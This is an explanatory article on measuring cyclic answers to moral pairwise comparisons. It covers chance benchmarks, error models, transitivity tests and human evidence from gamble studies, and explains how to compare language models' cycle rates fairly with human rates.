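# How often people give cyclic answers to moral comparisons, and how to compare language models with them

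## Cyclic answers and why the human rate matters

To study moral judgment, researchers often ask respondents which of two harms is worse, and repeat the question for many pairs of harms. Sometimes the answers form a cycle. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give an example from a military operation with three possible targets, which have equal military value and differ only in collateral damage. Attacking target A makes civilians watch enemy soldiers die, attacking B damages allies' tanks, and attacking C destroys an important religious site. The respondent judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Each answer sounds reasonable by itself, but no ranking of the three targets from worst to least bad agrees with all three answers.

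The respondent may be a person or a language model, the type of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Psychologists have looked for cyclic answers in people for decades, and researchers now look for them in models too. To claim that a model is less consistent than people, researchers need a human rate from comparable questions and have to decide exactly what to compare.

A cycle is a practical problem for anyone who relies on the answers, because the targets can't be ranked. If each target had a number, higher for worse, A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. The final choice then depends on the order of the questions. Suppose a commander compares two targets, rules out the worse one, and compares the other with the third. A commander who starts with A and B will attack C, one who starts with B and C will attack A,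 and one who starts with C and A will attack B. Decision theorists make a similar point with the "money pump", in which someone with a strict cycle of preferences accepts a series of trades, each attractive by itself, and ends up with the original item and less money.

### Terms

A pairwise comparison is a question about two items, here usually "which of these is worse?". In the forced-choice format, the respondent must pick one and cannot call them equal. Transitivity is the rule that, for any items A, B and C, if A is judged worse than B (written A ≻ B) and B is judged worse than C, then A is judged worse than C.

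A triple is three items and the three pairwise answers about them. The answers form a cycle if they are all strict and lead back to the start, either as A over B, B over C and C over A, or as the reverse. The cycle rate is the share of triples that form a cycle, so a respondent with 2 cycles in 35 triples has a cycle rate of 5.7%.

Checking triples is enough to detect longer cycles if the respondent has answered every pair. Suppose they chose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. They also compared A with C. If they chose C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If they chose A over C, then A, C and D do. The same argument reduces any longer cycle to a cyclic triple, so a complete set of forced choices with no cyclic triple always fits a single ranking.

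A respondent who is allowed to answer "equally bad" can break transitivity without giving a cycle. Suppose three accidents injure 100, 104 and 108 people. The respondent judges the first and second equally bad, and the second and third equally bad, but the third worse than the first. Indifference is not transitive in this case, perhaps because the respondent ignores differences below some threshold. Only the last of the three judgments is strict, and the accidents still have an obvious order. These answers violate transitivity as Wasson and colleagues state it, for "at least as morally wrong as", but not the strict version above.

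Forced choice hides the difference between preferring one option and finding both equally good. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, a review of studies that claimed to find intransitive choices, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) object that the format rules out indifference, though finding two options equally good is not irrational. A respondent who finds three harms about equally bad must still pick one from each pair, and those picks will sometimes form a strict cycle by chance.

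### What guessing would give

A triple contains three pairs, each with two possible answers, so there are eight possible answer patterns. Six of them match the six ways to rank three items, and the other two are cycles. A respondent who flips a fair coin for every pair would therefore give cyclic answers to 25% of triples on average.

As the number of items grows, a much smaller share of the possible sets of answers is fully transitive. Wasson and colleagues used seven moral principles (authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity), which make 21 pairs and 35 triples. There are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 forced choices. Only 7! = 5,040 of these (0.24%) contain no cycle, one for each ranking of the seven items.

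| Items | Pairs | Triples | Complete answer patterns | Fully transitive patterns | Average cycles from coin flips | Most cycles possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 (75%) | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 64 | 24 (37.5%) | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 (11.7%) | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 32,768 | 720 (2.2%) | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 (0.24%) | 8.75 | 14 |

The last column shows that the cycle rate cannot reach 100%. With seven items, at most 14 of the 35 triples can be cyclic, or 40%, so a rate of 25% is more than halfway to the maximum.

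To count the cycles, let w be the number of comparisons in which the respondent named a given item as the worse one. Every triple without a cycle has exactly one item that the respondent judged worse than both others, so the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all items is the number of triples without a cycle. The remaining triples are cycles. Seven items form 35 triples. A perfect ranking of them has w = 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the sum is 15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 35, which leaves no cycles. If every item has w = 3, the sum is 21 and there are 14 cycles. *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix* recounts that in 1940 Kendall and Babington Smith proposed a consistency test based on counts of this type.

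These benchmarks are useful at the extremes. A respondent who answers 21 forced choices without a cycle is very unlikely to have chosen at random. But a cycle rate below 25% shows only that the respondent was more consistent than chance, which almost anyone who reads the questions should be.

### Why a model's cycle rate needs a human figure

Published model rates usually fall well below 25%. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, and found cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when they judge such answers. It describes GPT-4o's rate as strong internal consistency and Gemini-2.5's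 as inconsistency. Those descriptions may be fair, but the percentages do not establish them without a human rate on the same triples. Gemini-2.5 would be ordinary if that rate were 15%, and even GPT-4o would do badly if it were 2%.

The rate of cyclic answers depends heavily on the items compared. A respondent will almost never cycle when comparing a stubbed toe, a broken leg and a massacre, but may cycle often over three thefts of similar size. A rate below 1% over 500 varied outcomes probably reflects both a firm ordering and a set of triples in which most comparisons were easy. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled each model's answers over repeated samples and different framings before looking for cycles, whereas a person in a typical survey answers each pair once.

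The number of cycles also depends on which answer departs from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that zero cycles indicate transitivity, but they doubt that a positive count shows how far a group of respondents is from being transitive. They imagine someone who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones among the integers from 0 to 101, with a single exception. There is one cycle if the exception is that 0 beats 2, but there are 100 if it is that 0 beats 101. The effect is smaller with seven harms, but it is still a problem. A respondent who follows a ranking except for reversing the worst harm and the least bad one has 5 cycles in 35 triples, a rate of 14%, from one odd answer in 21. If the respondent instead reverses two neighbours in the ranking, the result is another ranking, with no cycles. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, remarked that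 the only reasons given for counting triples were simplicity and convenience. One alternative is to count the fewest answers that one would have to reverse to reach a ranking, which is 1 in both integer examples.

Studies also differ in which triples they count, which changes how a cycle rate of, say, 15% compares with chance. *LFQA-HP-1M* treats a triple as not testable when the item shared by the first two comparisons wins both, since the last comparison cannot then produce a cycle. Dropping those triples raises the coin-flip benchmark from 25% to 33%. Also dropping the triples in which the shared item loses both comparisons raises it to 50%.

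Even a respondent who never gives cyclic answers may not be weighing the harms. Suppose a respondent always names the harm listed first. This respondent never cycles if the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and A–C, but always cycles if the last pair appears as C–A. Wasson and colleagues argue more generally that transitive answers are necessary for weighing moral values but not sufficient, because a process with no moral content can also produce a ranking.

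A human rate helps with most of these problems if it uses the same items, format and counting method, because easy triples and odd denominators then affect both rates. It does not help with habits that the model has and people do not, such as always choosing the first option, although that difference is part of what the comparison measures.

Wasson and colleagues deliberately leave out a human comparison because they ask whether a model's choices have any structure at all, which one can ask of a single system "without reference to a human benchmark". This seems right for their question. Someone who needs a stable ranking from a model is not helped by learning that people are just as unstable. But anyone choosing between a model and a human adviser needs both rates, as does anyone who presents cycles as a special defect of language models.

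### Three meanings of "worse than human"

The simplest meaning is that the model gives more cycles than people do in its raw answers. Researchers can test this by giving people and the model the same triples and comparing their cycle rates. If the average person gives 3 cycles on 35 triples (8.6%) and the model gives 2 (5.7%), the model is better by this standard. The comparison is easy to make and explain, and it is the relevant one for a user who will ask each question once and act on the answer, whatever produced it.

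"Worse" can also mean that the model gives more cycles than random error explains. People misread questions, lose concentration and change their minds about close cases, so even a respondent with a consistent ranking gives some cycles. Suppose that the people in the example above answer the same questions again and their 3 cycles occur on different triples each time, while the model's 2 cycles recur on the same triples even when the questions are reworded. The model still has the lower raw rate, but its cycles seem to come from how it judges those particular harms. Regenwetter and colleagues distinguish variability, where a respondent's choices change from time to time, from structural inconsistency, where the preferences themselves do not fit together.

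In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) put this second type of question to seven language models, with some comparisons taken from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ordering plus independent noise could produce the models' answers, using a condition stricter than the absence of cycles. In nearly all cases, the departures from this condition were too large for noise to explain. To show that the models are worse than humans, one would have to run the same test on people's answers and find smaller departures.

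Finally, the claim may concern the share of respondents who fail a test of transitivity. To measure this, one applies the same test to each respondent separately and counts the failures. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a study published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, applied three such tests to the moral choices of 28 individuals. This count can reveal differences between respondents that an average hides. A hundred people may average 3 cycles because each has about 3, or because ten of them have 30% or more of their triples in cycles while most of the others have few.

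The count is harder to apply to a model, because one model is one respondent and its failure share can only be 0% or 100%. Wasson and colleagues get a larger sample by testing each of five models on 12 sets of moral comparisons, or 60 sets in total. A share of those 60 sets differs from a share of 28 people, because the sets from one model are not independent respondents. For a single model, it makes more sense to ask what share of people do worse on the same set of questions.

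## Separating cycles from random error

Random error gives even a consistent respondent some cycles. How many depends on how often the respondent makes mistakes, and on which pairs.

### The noise-implied cycle rate

Suppose a respondent ranks three harms x, y and z from worst to least bad. The neighbouring pairs are x–y and y–z, and the outer pair is x–z. A pair's error rate is the probability that the respondent's answer contradicts this ranking, written e₁ for x–y, e₂ for y–z and e₃ for x–z. Suppose also that errors are independent, so a mistake on one pair doesn't change the probability of a mistake on another.

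If the respondent gets both neighbouring pairs right and the outer pair wrong, the answers are x over y, y over z and z over x, which is a cycle. If they get both neighbouring pairs wrong and the outer pair right, the answers form the reverse cycle. Any other set of mistakes just produces a different ranking. Adding the two probabilities gives the noise-implied cycle rate:

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃ + e₁e₂(1 − e₃)

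If all three error rates equal e, this simplifies to e(1 − e). A respondent with e = 0.1 gives cyclic answers to 9% of triples on average, which is about 3 of the 35 triples that seven harms form. With e = 0.2 the rate is 16%, or between 5 and 6 triples. With e = 0.5 the respondent answers at random, and the rate is 25%.

Researchers can't observe errors directly, because they don't know what the respondent really prefers, but they can ask the same question twice. If the preference has stayed the same, the two answers differ only when exactly one of them is a mistake. The probability of this, called the flip rate, is 2e(1 − e). With equal error rates, the noise-implied cycle rate is half the flip rate, so a respondent who changes 18% of their answers should give cycles on about 9% of triples.

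This shortcut can be badly wrong when some pairs are harder than others. If the error rate is 0.2 on both neighbouring pairs and 0.05 on the outer pair, the formula gives a cycle rate of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.07, or 7%. The flip rates of the three pairs are 32%, 32% and 9.5%, so the shortcut gives half their average of 24.5%, or about 12%. It overstates the noise because it weights the three pairs equally, while the cycle rate depends mostly on the outer pair, where a single mistake is enough to make a cycle. That pair is usually the easiest, since its two harms are furthest apart.

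The gap can be larger with more items. Suppose someone who ranks seven harms has an error rate of 30% on harms next to each other in the ranking, 15% on harms two places apart, 5% on harms three places apart and 1% on harms further apart. The formula predicts an average of 1.7 cycles among the 35 triples (4.9%). The shortcut of halving the average flip rate gives 10%, or 3.6 cycles. A respondent with 4 cycles would therefore look ordinary under the shortcut, although random error accounts for fewer than half of them.

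The shortcut can also understate the noise. If the error rates are 0.05 on the neighbouring pairs and 0.2 on the outer pair, the true figure is 18%, but the shortcut gives 8.5%. This could happen if y resembles each of the other harms in kind, while x and z have little in common and are hard to compare.

Estimating a separate error rate for each pair and using those rates in the full formula is safer. A pair with flip rate f has an error rate of (1 − √(1 − 2f))/2, so a flip rate of 32% gives an error rate of 20%. One person answering each pair twice doesn't supply enough data, because each pair's observed flip rate can only be 0% or 100%. Researchers need to estimate a pair's error rate from many respondents or ask one respondent about the pair many times.

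### Three tests on choice probabilities

The noise-implied cycle rate is an average, and a respondent may exceed it by chance. Researchers have developed formal tests of whether a transitive respondent could have produced a set of answers. Three of these tests use choice probabilities. P(xy) is the probability that the respondent names x as worse than y, so P(yx) = 1 − P(xy).

Weak stochastic transitivity requires a single ranking in which, whenever x ranks above y, the respondent chooses x over y with probability P(xy) ≥ ½. For any pair, the respondent may contradict the ranking up to half the time. Many papers state the condition for triples instead, requiring that P(xz) ≥ ½ whenever P(xy) ≥ ½ and P(yz) ≥ ½. The two versions can differ only when some probability is exactly ½.

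The high-certainty test used by Wasson and colleagues raises the threshold, requiring P(xy) ≥ 0.9 for every pair in which x ranks above y. If a respondent passes and their errors are independent, the noise-implied cycle rate cannot exceed 10%. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, use a similar name for a different condition: if P(xy) ≥ 0.9 and P(yz) ≥ 0.9, then P(xz) ≥ 0.9. They present it as stricter than weak stochastic transitivity, but as written it doesn't constrain a respondent whose probabilities never reach 0.9. For example, a respondent who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each with probability 0.8, satisfies the condition even though their usual answers form a cycle. Pass rates from different papers may not be comparable, since the papers may have used different versions of the test.

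The random utility model explains variable answers without assuming any errors. In this model, the respondent has several transitive rankings and draws one at random for each answer. P(xy) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above y.

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the model with an academic advisor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. From closest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Monday; B, C, A on Wednesday; and C, A, B on Friday. She therefore prefers A to B on two of the three days, B to C on two, and C to A on two. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though her ranking is transitive every day.

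The model still restricts the probabilities. Any three items must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

The limit holds because every individual ranking obeys it. In a given ranking, each of the statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "x is above z" scores 1 if true and 0 if false. If the first two are true, so is the third, and the first two scores minus the third come to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If at most one of the first two is true, the total is at most 1. The average over any mixture of rankings therefore can't exceed 1 either. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast the first advisor with another who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no set of teaching locations could produce them. To stay within the limit, he would have to pick A over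 C at least 80% of the time.

A respondent who passes the high-certainty test always passes weak stochastic transitivity too. Otherwise, passing one of these tests does not imply passing another. The table gives examples, each with the expected cycle rate if the respondent answered the three pairs independently.

| P(xy), P(yz), P(xz) | Weak stochastic transitivity | High-certainty test | Random utility model | Cycle rate |
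|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | pass | pass | pass | 9% |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | pass | fail | pass | 24% |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | fail | fail | pass | 28% |
| 1, 1, 0.9 | pass | pass | fail | 10% |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | pass | fail | fail | 50% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | fail | fail | fail | 52% |

Wasson and colleagues use two sets of probabilities for choosing x over y, y over z, and x over z to show that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the random utility model implies the other. With 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the more frequent answers form a cycle, but a mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities. With 1, 1 and 0.5, the respondent always chooses x over y and y over z, so every ranking in a mixture would have to put x above z, yet half the answers put z above x. The tie slightly complicates this example, because the condition for triples rejects it when applied in every order. Replacing 0.5 with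 0.6 removes the tie, and the respondent then passes weak stochastic transitivity but still fails random utility.

Random utility has a drawback as a test of consistency, because the model does not allow for mistakes. The respondent in the row with 1, 1, 0.9 makes an occasional mistake on one pair and fails, while the respondent in the row with 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 is close to guessing and passes. The cycle rate can't replace the test, though. If the first advisor's student asked his three questions on separate, randomly chosen days, a third of the triples would be cycles, which is more than coin flips would give.

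### Why seven items need a bigger test

For up to five items, a set of forced-choice probabilities fits the random utility model if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. This equivalence fails for six or more items, so it doesn't hold for the moral studies with seven principles.

The problem appears in an example with six harms, three severe (A, B and C) and three milder (a, b and c). The respondent always judges a severe harm worse than a milder one with a different letter. For example, they always judge A worse than b and c. They judge each harm worse half the time in every other pair, including pairs with the same letter, such as A and a. Every triple satisfies the triangle inequality.

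No mixture of rankings can produce these answers, however. Suppose one ranking in the mixture put a above A and b above B. Since A is always above b and B always above a, the ranking would run a, A, b, B and back to a, which is impossible. Each ranking can therefore contain at most one of the three reversals (a above A, b above B, c above C). This means the probabilities of the reversals can add up to at most 1, but in the respondent's answers they add up to 1.5.

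Wasson and colleagues deal with this by testing all the probabilities at once. They list all 5,040 rankings of seven principles and write each one as a row of 21 zeros and ones, with one digit for each pair of principles. A computer looks for weights on the rankings that are never negative, add up to 1 and reproduce all 21 probabilities. If such weights exist, the probabilities fit the model. A study of seven harms that checked only the triangle inequalities could pass a respondent who would fail this full test, although any respondent who broke one of the inequalities would certainly fail it too.

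### The true-and-error model

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his coauthors prefer the true-and-error model, which treats some answers as errors and estimates how often they occur. In this model, a respondent's true preferences may be cyclic and stay fixed during a session, but independent errors change some of the answers. Each pair has its own error rate, below ½. True preferences may differ between people, or between sessions for the same person.

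Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, estimate the error rates by asking each question more than once. Suppose a proportion p of respondents truly judge x worse than y, and everyone has error rate e on this pair. The probabilities for two presentations are:

- x both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- y both times: (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²
- one answer of each kind: 2e(1 − e)

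The last expression does not contain p, so the flip rate determines the error rate whatever people prefer. The model also implies that switches from x to y should be as common as switches from y to x, which can be tested.

Three pairs allow eight possible sets of true preferences, six transitive and two cyclic. To find the probability of observing a particular cycle, we multiply each set's probability by the probability of the mistakes that would turn it into that cycle, and add the results. A true ranking x, y, z contributes its probability times (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃, as derived above. If the observed cycle is the true one, it contributes its probability times (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃), because the respondent makes no mistakes. The transitive version of the model sets the probability of both true cycles to zero. If it fits significantly worse than the full model, the data contain cycles that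 error does not explain.

Asking each question twice makes it much easier to tell true cycles from errors, because errors rarely produce the same cycle twice. With an error rate of 0.1 on every pair, a transitive respondent gives some cycle 9% of the time in one pass through the three questions, but gives the same cycle in both passes only 0.7% of the time. A respondent whose true preferences are cyclic gives that cycle in both passes 53% of the time. Two passes also give enough data to test the true and error model itself. Birnbaum (2020) explains in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* that there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible combinations of answers and only 11 quantities to estimate: three error rates and the probabilities of the eight possible patterns of true preferences.

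The estimates depend on the assumption that repeated answers differ only through error. If respondents remember their first answer and repeat it, flips become rarer and the estimated error rate is too low, so accidental cycles look genuine. If they change their minds between the two presentations, the estimate is too high and may hide genuine cycles. A habit such as always choosing the harm listed first produces a flip every time the researcher swaps the order. Independent errors cannot push the flip rate above 50%, so a rate of 80%, say, would show that something other than random error is causing flips. Birnbaum and Schmidt repeated their questions both with the positions swapped and with them unchanged.

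People also differ in how often they make random errors. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) divided 327 respondents to questions about gambles into a more consistent and a less consistent group. Estimated error rates ranged across pairs from 0 to 4% in the first group and from 9% to 32% in the second. If we calculated the rate of cycles expected from random error using the average respondent, it would fit neither group well.

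### Proportions or whole response patterns

Regenwetter and colleagues test choice proportions, the share of presentations on which a respondent picked x over y. Birnbaum thinks researchers should instead analyse whole response patterns, the full set of answers from one pass through the questions. The difference matters for cyclic answers because a proportion does not record which answers the respondent gave together.

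Birnbaum's 2011 paper uses two imaginary people to show that choice proportions can be almost identical even when one person never gives cyclic answers and the other always does. Each person answers the same three questions 100 times. The first person's answers follow the ranking x, y, z 33 times, z, x, y 33 times and y, z, x 34 times. The second gives a cycle every time, 66 times in one direction and 34 times in the other. The proportions for x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.66, 0.67 and 0.33 for the first person, and 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34 for the second. Both sets of proportions satisfy the triangle inequality and violate weak stochastic transitivity. Birnbaum's 2020 paper adds a case that passes both tests although two thirds of the response patterns are cycles.

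The argument for using proportions is mostly practical. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), by the same three psychologists as *Transitivity of Preferences*, points out that a full account of the response patterns for five items has 1,023 free parameters, and that an experiment of realistic size would leave about a thousand patterns unobserved. The proportions need only 10 parameters. For seven harms, the numbers are 2,097,151 and 21. Using proportions requires assuming that answers to different questions are independent and that their probabilities stay the same during the study. The 2010 paper recommends putting unrelated questions between the ones of interest, so that respondents don't simply repeat answers they remember.

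Birnbaum doubts that unrelated questions are enough. He reanalysed data from 18 people who had answered the same 10 choices 20 times. If answers were independent and their probabilities constant, two passes through the choices should agree no more when they are close together than when they are far apart. For 15 of the 18 people, agreement fell the further apart the passes were, which suggests that their preferences drifted during the study. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) also reports people who reversed all 20 of their answers between one block of questions and another, which would almost never happen if answers were independent.

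Regenwetter and colleagues object to models that treat variability as error. If someone chooses x over y about half the time, such a model may need an error rate near 50%, which explains very little. Birnbaum replies that a model without errors is too easy to reject. Suppose one gamble is better than another in every respect, and people change their answers 18% of the time when the question is repeated. That implies an error rate of 10%, so about 10% of answers should favour the worse gamble even if nobody prefers it. A strict random utility model allows no such answers, so it fails once the sample is large enough.

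According to Birnbaum, Regenwetter and four coauthors conceded in a 2013 reply that tests on proportions misdiagnose his hypothetical cases, but argued that the true-and-error model either assumes independent answers too or becomes untestable. Birnbaum responds that errors can be independent even when answers are not. He imagines someone who faces the same choice twice in each of 20 blocks, and who picks the first option both times in 8 blocks and the second option both times in the other 12. If the answers were independent, the two answers within a block would be expected to differ in 48% of blocks, but this person's never do. The true-and-error model fits these answers perfectly, with an error rate of zero and a preference that changed between blocks.

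Birnbaum is right that a set of proportions can satisfy the triangle inequality even when every response pattern is a cycle. It is less clear how often this matters in practice, since a person who always gives cycles but keeps changing their direction would be strange. In 2011 both sides also considered the evidence for cyclic preferences between gambles weak, although Birnbaum's 2020 reanalysis found convincing evidence of them in 3 of 11 triples. The objection about the number of patterns is much weaker for three harms, which have only eight possible patterns. A researcher with seven harms can analyse the patterns one triple at a time, but this requires 35 overlapping tests.

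The dispute may not arise for a language model. If each question goes to the model in a new conversation, with fixed wording and settings, the answers are independent, and the response patterns contain no information beyond the probability of each answer. This no longer holds if the model answers all the questions in one conversation, because its earlier choices are then part of the input.

### Which test suits which data

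The choice of test depends mainly on how often the respondent answered each pair and on whether the researchers kept the individual answers.

| Data | Suitable analysis | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Each person answered each pair once | Count cycles and compare with the noise-implied rate | Error rates must come from another sample with similar questions |
| Each person answered each pair twice in one session | True-and-error model, fitted to a group | Memory of the first answers lowers the estimated error |
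| One person answered each pair many times | Weak stochastic transitivity and random utility; true-and-error if pairs repeat within sessions | Preferences may drift during a long study |
| Only the choice proportions survive | Weak stochastic transitivity and random utility | A pass does not rule out cyclic response patterns |
| Choice probabilities read directly from a model | Weak stochastic transitivity, high-certainty test and random utility | An identical question gives an identical probability, so there are no flips to measure |

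Wasson and colleagues and Song and colleagues get their probabilities from how likely the model is to begin its answer with each option's label, so they can check each condition directly. Researchers studying people have only a sample of answers. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, for example, each person's proportions came from 15 choices for each pair of five items. When a person's proportions broke a triangle inequality, the researchers tested those proportions further with statistical software.

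Applying a threshold to raw human proportions would be unfair to people, especially in the high-certainty test. Suppose a person follows a single ranking of seven harms with probability 0.95 on every pair, which is above the required 0.9, and answers each pair 10 times. They have a 91% chance of following the ranking at least 9 times on any one pair, but only a 15% chance of doing so on all 21 pairs. A model with the same probabilities would pass every time, because its probabilities are known exactly. To compare the two fairly, researchers need to either test whether the person's answers are compatible with probabilities of at least 0.9, or draw the same number of answers from the model and apply the same rule to both.

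## Why people cycle, and how often they do in non-moral choices

Some decision rules produce cycles even when people apply them without mistakes. Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about how many people use such rules. Most of their evidence comes from choices between small gambles, where a researcher can set the exact probabilities and prizes.

### Rules that lead to cycles

In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described the semiorder, an ordering in which differences below a threshold count as no difference. The accidents that injure 100, 104 and 108 people fit a semiorder with a threshold of 5 injuries. Indifference isn't transitive in a semiorder, but strict judgments can't form a cycle, because A counts as worse than B only if its harm exceeds B's by more than the threshold. If A were worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, A's harm would have to exceed itself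 by more than three times the threshold.

Forced choice removes this protection, because the respondent must also answer the pairs that fall below the threshold. Someone who always judges 108 injuries worse than 100, but flips a coin for 100 against 104 and for 104 against 108, gives a cycle 25% of the time. Someone who flips a coin for all three pairs gives a cycle equally often.

A person following a lexicographic semiorder decides between options that are close on one attribute by comparing them on a second, rather than by choosing at random. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, compare the basic idea to alphabetising words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In a lexicographic semiorder, the values on the first attribute need only be close enough for the second to matter.

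Suppose an employer compares job applicants two at a time. If their test scores differ by more than 10 points, the employer picks the applicant with the higher score. Otherwise the employer picks the one with more experience.

| Applicant | Test score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 6 |
| B | 108 | 4 |
| C | 116 | 2 |

A and B are 8 points apart, so the employer goes by experience and picks A. B and C are also 8 points apart, so the employer picks B. But A and C are 16 points apart, so the employer goes by the score and picks C. These choices form a cycle, and the employer will repeat it every time.

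Whether the choices form a cycle depends on the threshold. An employer who ignores differences of up to 5 points would rank these applicants C, B, A by score, and one who ignores up to 20 points would rank them A, B, C by experience. To detect someone using this rule, a researcher has to find steps smaller than the person's threshold that add up to more than it. The similarity heuristic, which comes up again with moral choices, works in much the same way.

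People can also give cyclic answers by comparing options outcome by outcome. Suppose three gambles depend on the colour of a marble, and each colour is equally likely.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Y | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Z | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Y pays $10 more than X on red and on white, while X pays $20 more on blue. Someone who picks whichever gamble is more likely to pay more will choose Y. Someone who minds missing $20 on one color more than missing $10 on two will choose X. The other two pairs have the same structure, so the first person chooses Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, and the second person gives the reverse cycle. Researchers call the first rule "most probable winner". The second person makes the kind of comparison that the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden described in their 1982 regret theory. All three gambles offer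 the same prizes with the same chances, so anyone who valued each gamble separately would find them equally good.

### Tversky's gambles and applicants

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the best-known attempt to catch people using a lexicographic semiorder. Its main experiment used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $5.00 |
| B | 33% | $4.75 |
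| C | 38% | $4.50 |
| D | 42% | $4.25 |
| E | 46% | $4.00 |

Tversky showed the chances of winning as pie charts without numbers, which made the chances in neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Someone who ignores differences in chance of up to 10 percentage points would choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E for the larger prize, but E over A for the better chance. Applying this rule to every pair would make 5 of the 10 triples cycles, the most that five items allow.

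Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the 8 who seemed most intransitive. These 8 then chose between each pair 20 times, with other gambles in between. Tversky treated a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity. By Birnbaum and Gutierrez's count, 4 of the 8 appeared to show the predicted cycle on A, C and E.

A second experiment asked about hypothetical applicants, but presented each pair only three times. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reviews both experiments and notes that almost every participant violated weak stochastic transitivity at least once. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with five items, someone who guessed every answer would give at least one cycle 88% of the time.

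Selecting participants was reasonable if Tversky wanted to show that some people have cyclic preferences. But it makes his results nearly useless for estimating how common such preferences are, because the 8 people selected were not typical of the 18. Several later studies tested unselected people, or at least reported how many of those tested met Tversky's criterion. To meet it, someone had to choose the larger prize in at least 75% of the comparisons between neighbouring gambles, and also prefer E to A. Birnbaum and Gutierrez list 13 of 36 people as meeting the criterion in an additional study by Tversky, 7 of 21 in a 1977 study by Montgomery, and 8 of 22 in a 1987 study by Budescu and Weiss. Lindman and Lyons used a different analysis in 1978 and judged 22 of 42 people more likely to be intransitive than not.

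These rates of a third to a half are probably too high, because the criterion does little to exclude cycles caused by random error. If a study presents each of the four neighbouring pairs twice, someone who guesses will meet the 75% requirement about one time in seven. They must also choose E over A, but guessing will often produce that too.

### Do Tversky's data show cyclic preferences?

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's gamble data with a more suitable statistical test, and only one violation of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested whether a changing mixture of transitive rankings could explain the choices. Six of the 8 participants had choice proportions outside the limits of this random utility model, but sampling error could explain all but one of these departures. The remaining one may also have been due to chance,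 because Tversky had picked the 8 from a group of 18, and a test at the 5% level rejects a true model about one time in 20.

In 2006, Iverson, Myung and Karabatsos reanalysed the data using Bayesian methods and concluded instead that Tversky's participants violated weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues object to a similar, earlier Bayesian analysis because the models it compared did not include mixtures of rankings. The two conclusions are compatible, as the example of the academic advisor shows.

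Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the gamble experiment with 18 students, this time without selecting them. Each student saw three sets of five gambles and chose between every pair within a set 20 times. The first set used Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, the second used money gambles with equal expected values, and the third offered goods such as coffees, film rentals and paperbacks. The students knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for real.

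Only 2 of the 54 tests (18 students on three sets) rejected the random utility model, which is about what one would expect by chance. Both came from the same student. The test had reasonable power. When the researchers simulated choices from 1,000 randomly selected sets of probabilities that violated the model, it rejected the model for 77% of them. But a person can pass this test and still give cycles, as Birnbaum's examples of cyclic response patterns show.

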